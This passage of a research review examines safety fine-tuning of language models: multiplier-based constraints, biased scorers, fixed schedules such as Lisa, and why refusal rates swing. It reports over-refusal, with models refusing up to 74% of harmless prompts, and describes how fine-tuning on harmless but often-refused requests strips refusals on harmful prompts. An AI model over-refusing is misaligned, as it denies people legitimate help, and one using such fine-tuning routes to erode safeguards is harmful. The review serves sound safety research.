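*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) provides a longer record. It limits the average number of questions that a coding model asks before writing a program. With limits of 0.5 and 0.75 questions per task, λ rose early and then levelled off above zero during 80 rounds of training. With a limit of 1, λ was positive only at times, and with looser limits it stayed at zero. Theory predicts this pattern as a limit is loosened until it no longer restricts the policy. The levelling off is also some of the clearest evidence that multiplier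 training of a language model can settle, although this constraint is unrelated to safety.

*LACONIC* (2026) reports a severe overshoot in a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model trained with a limit on answer length. In one version, the penalty applied to every token whenever λ was positive, even in answers already within the limit. The average answer shrank to fewer than 10 tokens, and accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered, so its final score doesn't reveal the collapse. The equivalent in safety training would be a model that temporarily refuses almost everything.

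### A biased scorer can control the multiplier

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) contains the most detailed multiplier curves from safety training. Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that reads images and text, with two limits and a multiplier for each. The limits allowed the model to give harmful help on at most 10% of harmful prompts and to refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. Another model estimated the probability that each reply was harmful or a refusal.

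At a resting point, the multiplier is either at zero, at its cap, or somewhere in between. Han shows that the scorer's average error, or bias, determines which. If the scorer overstates the true rate by b and the multiplier settles between zero and the cap, it holds the true rate at the limit minus b.

Han tested this by distorting the scores without changing their order. When the distortion inflated the scores, both multipliers rose to their cap of 10. When it deflated them, the harm multiplier returned to zero, and the model gave harmful help on about 12% of test prompts, no better than training without a limit. Each result held in all three runs. A hard switch would have the same weakness, since a large enough bias in the scores would make it apply safety updates always or never.

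The problem also arose without deliberate distortion. One scorer's estimate of the refusal rate on harmless prompts was 18%, when the labelled rate was 2%. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model away from refusing. Han corrected the scorer's average using a few hundred labelled replies, which let the harm multiplier settle and the refusal multiplier fall to zero. Averaged over three runs, the rate of harmful help on test prompts was 8.9% without limits, 7.6% with the biased scorer and 4.8% after the correction.

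A multiplier can also rise without affecting the policy. GRPO, a common training method for language models, compares several replies to the same prompt and divides the differences between their rewards by the spread of those rewards. Suppose two replies to a harmful prompt have harm scores of 0.1 and 0.3. Under Han's reward formula, 1 − (1 + λ) × harm score, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.7 when λ is 0, and 0.5 and −0.5 when λ is 4. After GRPO's rescaling, both pairs become +1 and −1. In runs with this flaw, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. Han fixes this by either rescaling each objective separately before applying the multiplier or leaving out the rescaling.

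In another set of single runs of 80 updates each, Han varied the harm limit:

- With a limit of 20%, λ peaked at 0.98 and was back at zero from update 53 onwards.
- With 10%, it rose to 2.0 and eased to 1.4.
- With 5%, it was still rising at the end, although it settled in a run of 120 updates.

These curves show no repeated cycle, but a cycle of a few hundred updates, like the one in the one-parameter example, wouldn't have had time to appear.

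Han also found that the value λ settles at may not work as a fixed weight. Holding it at 1.42, the final value in the 10% run, gave 12.0% harmful help, compared with 7.6% for the adaptive run. Holding it at the peak of 2 gave 8.1%. Chance may account for some of these differences, because the benefit of the adaptive limit ranged from 0.2 to 5.7 points across three runs.

Each of Han's updates used eight prompts with four replies each. If half the prompts were harmful, a hard switch would have to estimate the harm rate from 16 replies. At a true rate of 10%, a yes-or-no count of 16 independent replies has a standard error of 7.5 points. Because the replies come from only four prompts, the error rises to about 12 points if half the variance lies between prompts. Han's scores are probabilities, which are less noisy than a count, and the multiplier responds to a moving average. But a hard switch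 on batches this small would respond mostly to noise.

### Lisa and fixed schedules

A fixed schedule alternates between safety and performance training without measuring safety. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one for companies that let customers fine-tune a language model on their own data, which may include harmful examples. The schedule runs a set number of updates on safety data, then a set number on the customer's data, and repeats.

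They tested this on Llama2-7B with 5,000 customer examples, a tenth of which were harmful. A moderation model flagged harmful replies. With 900 safety updates and 100 customer updates per cycle, the final model gave harmful replies to 37.3% of malicious prompts. The rate rose to 46.0% with 500 of each and to 48.4% with 100 safety updates and 900 customer updates. With no safety updates, it was 51.6%.

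To explain the difference, Huang and colleagues measured drift, the distance the model's weights move between one switch and the next. Drift was smallest with 900 safety updates per cycle. In a separate comparison with Lisa, the plain schedule still drifted considerably after 20,000 updates, and the gradient of the combined loss fell at first and then began to grow again. The researchers suggest that excess drift causes the loss of safety. The comparison between schedules can't establish this, because the schedules with less drift also contained more safety training.

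Lisa keeps the schedule and adds a proximal penalty, (ρ/2) × the squared distance from the weights at the last switch. With 100 safety updates and 900 customer updates per cycle, it had these effects:

| Penalty strength, ρ | Harmful replies | Accuracy on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 95.4% |
| 0.1 | 47.4% | 96.3% |
| 1 | 40.9% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 36.3% | 94.5% |

This is better evidence because the amount of safety training stays the same, but the penalty also holds the model near its safe starting point. When Huang and colleagues used the penalty without any safety data, the harmful rate averaged 32.5%, lower than Lisa's 39.6%, while task accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.0%. Some of Lisa's benefit may therefore come from learning less from the customer's data. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Lisa lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 22.1% to 17.9% but raised Mistral-7B's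 from 24.3% to 28.0%.

Drift in the weights doesn't measure how much the harmful rate swings within a cycle. Each cycle ends with 900 updates on the customer's data alone, so the final model is taken at what is probably the least safe point in the cycle.

### Schedules compared with thresholds

In the one-parameter example, a performance update adds 0.1 to w and a safety update subtracts 0.3. A schedule of three performance updates for each safety update keeps w cycling around its starting value, whether or not that is within the limit. With nine to one, w rises by 0.6 every ten updates indefinitely. A threshold corrects the ratio automatically, because it adds safety updates until w comes back down. In problems where the gains level off, a schedule can settle, but it settles near the best point for a fixed weighted sum, which needn't be near the limit.

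A schedule has the advantage that measurement noise can't trigger a switch. Longer phases cause larger swings in w. With a step size of 0.001, alternating 750 performance updates with 250 safety updates moves w up and down by 0.75, while alternating three performance updates with one safety update moves it by only 0.003.

*Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) compares a schedule with a performance-based trigger on Llama3-8B. The two goals were to match human preferences and to imitate good answers to instructions, with no safety limit. The schedule, ALRIGHT, picks a goal at random for each update with a fixed probability. The trigger, MAXRIGHT, trains whichever goal is further from its best achievable loss, after weighting. MAXRIGHT can save memory by measuring both losses once every few updates and using old values in between, but some of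 its choices are then based on outdated losses.

With equal weights, the models won 85.8% of comparisons after ALRIGHT and 86.1% after MAXRIGHT. With the other two weightings tested, ALRIGHT had a higher win rate and scored better on a test of general knowledge. Training on one goal and then the other in two long phases gave a win rate of 65.6%. Switching frequently therefore made a much larger difference than what triggered each switch.

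In a later test, Lisa only partly prevented fine-tuning from making models more harmful. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, fine-tuned newer models on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. On a sentiment task, Qwen-3.5-4B's harmful rate was 35.0% before this fine-tuning, 54.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.9% after Lisa. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 78.6%, 91.0% and 88.7%. Lisa has no safety limit, so its schedule did not add safety training as the harmful rate rose.

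Their alternative applies the same kind of minimal correction as safe gradient flow to each fine-tuning update. The harmful rates ended close to their starting values, at 34.0% for the Qwen model and 77.6% for the Llama model, but the Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K was only 26.7%, compared with 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With the method's settings, one update can also remove the whole estimated violation, so errors in an estimate from a small batch carry over fully into the correction. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to the constraint to allow for this noise.

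### Which studies measured oscillation?

None of these studies reports the number of switches or limit crossings, so the evidence on chattering is especially thin.

| Study | Record of training | Evidence about oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| Han | Multipliers and smoothed costs | Measured slow changes over 80 updates |
| *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* | Multiplier and number of questions | Measured settling over 80 rounds |
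| *LACONIC* | Answer length and accuracy | Measured one large overshoot and recovery |
| Dai and colleagues | Multiplier and smoothed cost, first round only | Measured the multiplier's response, but not lasting stability |
| Huang and colleagues | Safety loss, gradient size and drift | Measured movement of the weights, but not swings in harmful replies |
| Wu and colleagues | Accuracy and length of occasional checkpoints | Inferred stability from checkpoints and final scores |
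| Entesari and Fazlyab | Mainly final scores | Inferred preserved safety from final scores |

For CRT, the missing measurement would be easy to make, because the program already selects either accuracy or length as the training objective at every update. Researchers could record those selections and, to measure the noise, run the same test on two separate sets of answers from the frozen reference.

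## Why do refusal rates swing during safety fine-tuning?

Refusal rates swing because safety training also makes models refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and training them to answer those harmless prompts can weaken their refusal of harmful ones. These effects can move refusal rates by tens of percentage points even when training doesn't switch between safety and performance updates. Most studies that track refusals through training show one large rise or a gradual shift, and none of those discussed here shows chattering.

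### Refusals with more data and more training

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) trained four models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives the model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and makes the preferred one relatively more likely. Every training prompt had drawn an unsafe answer from the model, and the preferred answer was a safe one from a different model. The training data therefore contained no harmless requests.

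The researchers measured over-refusal on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that sound toxic, by searching the replies for typical refusal phrases. Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate climbed after more than 2,000 training examples and passed 20% at about 4,000. Qwen-2.5-72B's rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples, at the same batch size and learning rate. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was steady at first, but with 50,000 examples the model refused up to 35% of the full test and 70% of its hardest prompts.

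The larger Llama model was trained with a ten times higher learning rate and eight times larger batches, so these figures do not show that it needs less data to start over-refusing. Each point is a separately trained model, not a stage in a single run. The largest training sets also included prompts from additional sources.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, saved a checkpoint after every epoch, or full pass through the training data, for up to 12 epochs. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and still answer other questions about politics. One version of their training data paired about 40,000 harmful political prompts with refusals and included no harmless prompts. After four epochs, the model had changed as follows:

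| Measure | Before training | After four epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful political prompts | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe responses on three general safety tests | 26.3% | 0.14% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest | 2.0% | 74.0% |

After learning to refuse political prompts, the model also refused more of other harmful requests, which was useful, but it began refusing more harmless requests too. Further training did not reverse the rise in refusals of harmless requests. After 12 epochs, two runs with different random seeds still refused an average of about 70% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

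Refusal rates moved differently when the training data also included about 5,000 general harmless prompts with helpful answers. With a smaller set of political refusals, over-refusal after four epochs was 15.2% if the helpful answers came from an outside dataset and 5.2% if the model had written them. But training on the model's own answers undid much of the general safety gain. After 12 epochs, over-refusal was 3.0% and the rate of unsafe responses was back up to 20.6%, not far below its starting rate.

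The harmless prompts also made the runs less steady. The rate of unsafe responses varied across a run's epochs by about 11 points on average when the data included outside answers to general prompts, and by about half a point when it contained only refusals. Later checkpoints tended to refuse fewer prompts of every kind, although López-Ávila and colleagues note that individual runs did not move steadily in one direction.

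Refusals can become more likely before any reply changes. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* measures this with refusal probability, the total probability a model assigns to a fixed list of refusals. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The refusal probability rose for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that resembled them. In the early and middle phases of training, it reached about 10% even for a question about how hurricanes form.

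### How refusals spread to similar prompts

An update changes parameters that many prompts share. For a small step, the effect of training on prompt x on the reply to another prompt x′ is roughly

step size × K(x′, x) × current error on x,

where K measures how far the gradients for the two prompts overlap. If K is large, teaching the model to refuse x also makes it refuse x′.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* estimates K for the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses. It compares 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The overlap between harmful prompts and lookalikes was high at the start of safety training and stayed roughly constant throughout. Standard fine-tuning therefore taught the model to refuse without making it much better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

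*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) identifies some of the features that prompts share. A harmful training prompt usually contains harmless parts, such as a description of an event or a plea for help. When the researchers removed the harmful wording from training prompts, safety-trained models often refused what was left. The models refused these remnants less often as rephrasing made them less like the original prompts.

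The more harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes overlap, the more lookalikes a model ends up refusing when it is trained to refuse harmful prompts. Suppose we measure refusal in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the refusal rate. A model starts at −2 (12%) for harmful prompts and −4 (2%) for lookalikes, and each update on one kind of prompt moves the other kind by a fraction k as much. Getting harmful prompts to 3 (95%) takes an increase of 5. If k is 0.8, the lookalikes go up by 4 and the model refuses half of them, compared with an increase of 1 and a refusal rate of 5% if k is 0.2.

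Suppose the data contains equal numbers of harmful prompts with refusals and lookalikes with helpful answers, and each kind affects the model in proportion to the model's current error rate on it, as in ordinary fine-tuning. With k = 0.8 and a step size of 0.1, over-refusal rises from 2% to a peak of about 16% after 120 updates. It falls to 5% at about update 900, and by then the model also refuses 95% of harmful prompts.

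This is a single overshoot from a fixed data mix. At the start, the model makes nearly all its errors on harmful prompts, so the refusal examples dominate training. The harmless lookalikes start to matter only after the model has begun to refuse them. With k = 0.2, the peak is only about 3%.

Refusals are also easy to learn because they resemble one another, which probably speeds up the early rise in refusals. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give the same one-sentence refusal to 1,000 prompts. The training loss was almost zero by the end of the first epoch. When they used ordinary answers to the same prompts, the loss was still above 1 after 300 updates.

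### Why damping cannot separate the prompts

Halving the step size in this example makes everything take twice as long, but over-refusal still peaks at about 16%. Similarly, a damped multiplier can stop the weight on safety from swinging, but it does not change k.

The limitation is clearest when k is 1. Every update then changes the log-odds of refusal by the same amount for harmful prompts and lookalikes, so the two stay 2 apart. A model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts must also refuse 73% of lookalikes, however smoothly training reaches that point. A controller can only raise or lower both refusal rates together.

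When k is below 1, training can separate the two kinds of prompt, but only if the data includes lookalikes with helpful answers. Without them, nothing in training reduces over-refusal, and a safety margin increases it. With k = 0.8 and no lookalikes in the data, tightening the limit on answered harmful requests from 5% to 1% raises over-refusal from 49% to 78%.

### How helpful answers weaken refusals

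Wang and colleagues studied movement in the opposite direction by fine-tuning safety-trained models on harmless requests that the models tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. An automatic content filter flagged none of the training examples. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts. A judge model scored each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

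| Fine-tuning data | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01 |
| Ordinary harmless examples | 1.13 |
| Harmless examples that the model tended to refuse | 2.82 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.64 |

After training on the requests it had tended to refuse, the model used no refusal phrase in 94% of its AdvBench replies, up from 1%. The average score of 2.82 means that many of these replies were not very harmful, so the 94% overstates the loss of safety. The model's refusal rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose only from 3.0% to 3.5%, so a test limited to such prompts would not have detected the loss.

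The loss of refusals did not always carry over to harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues found that whether it did depended on how strongly the model had initially refused the training requests, and on whether the model could fit the data by learning a narrow exception. In some preliminary runs on a smaller Llama model, compliance with harmful prompts rose early and then mostly fell back, although the data mix stayed the same.

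After training on the same harmless requests paired with refusals, the model refused every AdvBench prompt, but it also refused every ordinary harmless prompt in a separate test. When the training data used 154 different refusals instead of one repeated sentence, the model still refused 66.5% of the ordinary prompts.

These results matter for threshold-triggered switching because chattering requires performance updates that raise the safety cost near the limit. Ordinary instruction data may raise the cost only slowly, so a hard switch might rarely trigger. Data meant to correct over-refusal could raise it much faster. Two training runs with the same switching rule and limit could therefore behave quite differently depending on their performance data.

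### Do any of these movements count as oscillation?

For the refusal rate to oscillate, it would have to rise, fall and rise again within one run, by more than measurement noise can explain. Researchers could attribute the oscillation to switching only if the reversals also followed the changes between safety and performance updates. None of these experiments used a threshold to choose between the two kinds of update, so they cannot show the chattering that a hard switch causes.

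Most of these studies would also have missed a short oscillation. López-Ávila and colleagues saved one checkpoint per epoch, and each epoch was at least 4,000 updates at their batch size, so a cycle of even a few hundred updates would not appear in their curves. Small changes between their checkpoints are also hard to interpret, because two runs that differed only in the random seed could be up to 8 points apart on XSTest at the same epoch.

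Wang and colleagues' preliminary runs come closest to an oscillation, but they report only one early rise and one partial recovery. The calculation above produces the same shape for over-refusal without feedback from a measured cost.

Two other studies add indirect evidence. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracks which components of Llama-3-8B produce refusals during safety training and finds that the set changes gradually. It compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, so it would not show whether components drop out and later return. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tracks refusals of harmful and harmless prompts across checkpoints and finds no effect from the order of the training data. This is some reason to doubt that order matters much when the data mix is fixed, but switching at a safety threshold changes the mix as well as the order.

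A change of data partway through training can have a larger effect. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, trained models to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they didn't know the answer to. Models that learned safety refusals before knowledge refusals lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. The opposite order largely avoided this. The two kinds of refusal shift the models' internal activity in similar directions, so training one can strengthen the other. The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show whether refusals overshot and recovered during training.

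A direct test of chattering would measure both refusal rates every few updates on the same prompts and record which kind of update came before each measurement. A control run would mix safety and performance gradients in every update, in the same overall proportion as the switched run. If the refusal rates repeatedly reversed direction in the switched run but not in the control, switching would be the likely cause.

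The swings might be clearer in the over-refusal rate than in the rate of answered harmful requests. A given change in log-odds moves a rate near 50% about five times as far as a rate near 5%. If a switch in training changed the log-odds of refusal by 0.4 for both harmless and harmful prompts, a 50% over-refusal rate would change by about 10 points, but a 5% rate of answered harmful requests would change by only about 2.

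### Training data that reduces the conflict

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). The models refused between 0.3% and 40.7% of harmless prompts, and several almost never complied with harmful ones. This suggests that developers can improve one rate without worsening the other, but the models differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show what happens within one training run.

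Contrastive refinement, the method in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, is meant to reduce the overlap before ordinary safety fine-tuning begins. It uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes to train the model to represent the two types differently. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of OR-Bench prompts that the model answered rose from 34% to 71%, while safe replies to harmful prompts fell from 95% to 94%.

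Adding the same 250 lookalikes directly to the fine-tuning data raised the share to only 53%. On Llama-3-8B, adding them had no effect on OR-Bench, while contrastive refinement raised the share from 59% to 85%. In the calculation, contrastive refinement lowers k, while the extra examples push against over-refusal, but only weakly because there are 250 of them among 21,000.

The paper's proof shows only that the method lowers an upper bound on the gradient overlap, which does not guarantee that the overlap itself falls. The stronger evidence is that the overlap fell substantially when measured directly. The method also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 45% to 39% on one question-answering test and from 56% to 51% on another.

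López-Ávila and colleagues used pairs of prompts on the same political subject, one asking for facts and the other for persuasion. Adding about 5,000 of the factual prompts, with answers, cut refusals of similar prompts in a separate test from 32.9% to 4.2%. It also cut refusals of the matching harmful prompts slightly, from 91.9% to 87.7%. In a later comparison, this kind of data barely changed over-refusal on XSTest, which suggests that it helps mostly with prompts like those in the training data.

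*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents 16,000 prompts that sound harmful but have a harmless reading. The training replies distinguish the safe and unsafe readings, answer the safe one and explain the concern about the other. The paper compares training on a mix of 1,300 of these examples and 12,000 general ones with training on general data alone.

The share of harmless prompts that Llama-3-8B answered, either fully or partially and safely, rose from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own test, but only from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench. Some of the gain therefore seems specific to prompts like those in the training data. Safety scores stayed the same or improved slightly.

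Training on FalseReject examples with written-out reasoning also corrected a model that refused too little. After training on general reasoning examples, Llama-3-8B responded safely to only 17% of AdvBench prompts. Adding the FalseReject examples raised this to 100%, and the model still gave useful replies to every OR-Bench prompt. The baselines had no additional safety data, so these comparisons don't show how much better FalseReject is than the same amount of other safety data.

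Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the wording of the safety replies instead of adding prompts. A typical reply opens with a stock refusal and then explains the problem with the request. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the safety replies:

| Safety replies in the training data | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts answered |
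|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and explanation | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% | 5% |

Dropping the stock refusal nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts the model answered, but slightly reduced safety on this test. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, average compliance was about the same with or without the stock refusal.

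Further tests suggest that the stock opening teaches the model to associate refusal with individual words. When Kim and Kim added it only to replies to prompts containing "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" prompts the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while results for most other risky words changed much less. Repeating the same wording also contributes. Using 15 differently worded refusals raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 55%, while replacing the refusal with "Thank you for asking!" raised it only to 44%.

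OpenAI has moved away from training models simply to refuse. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), it trained o3 with refusals and GPT-5 Thinking with safe completions, an approach that focuses on whether the reply itself is safe.

None of these studies combined its remedy with a hard switch, but a simple calculation gives an idea of the effect. Suppose safety updates train on harmful prompts, performance updates train on harmless lookalikes, and each update shifts the log-odds of refusal by one step on its own kind of prompt and by k steps in the same direction on the other kind. To stay at the limit, safety updates must make up k/(1 + k) of the total, and the log-odds of over-refusal then fall by an average of 1 − k steps per update. Lowering k from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the required share of safety updates from four in nine to one in six and makes the log-odds of over-refusal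 fall four times as fast. Each performance update also raises the log-odds of answering a harmful prompt by only a quarter as much, so the model overshoots the limit by less.
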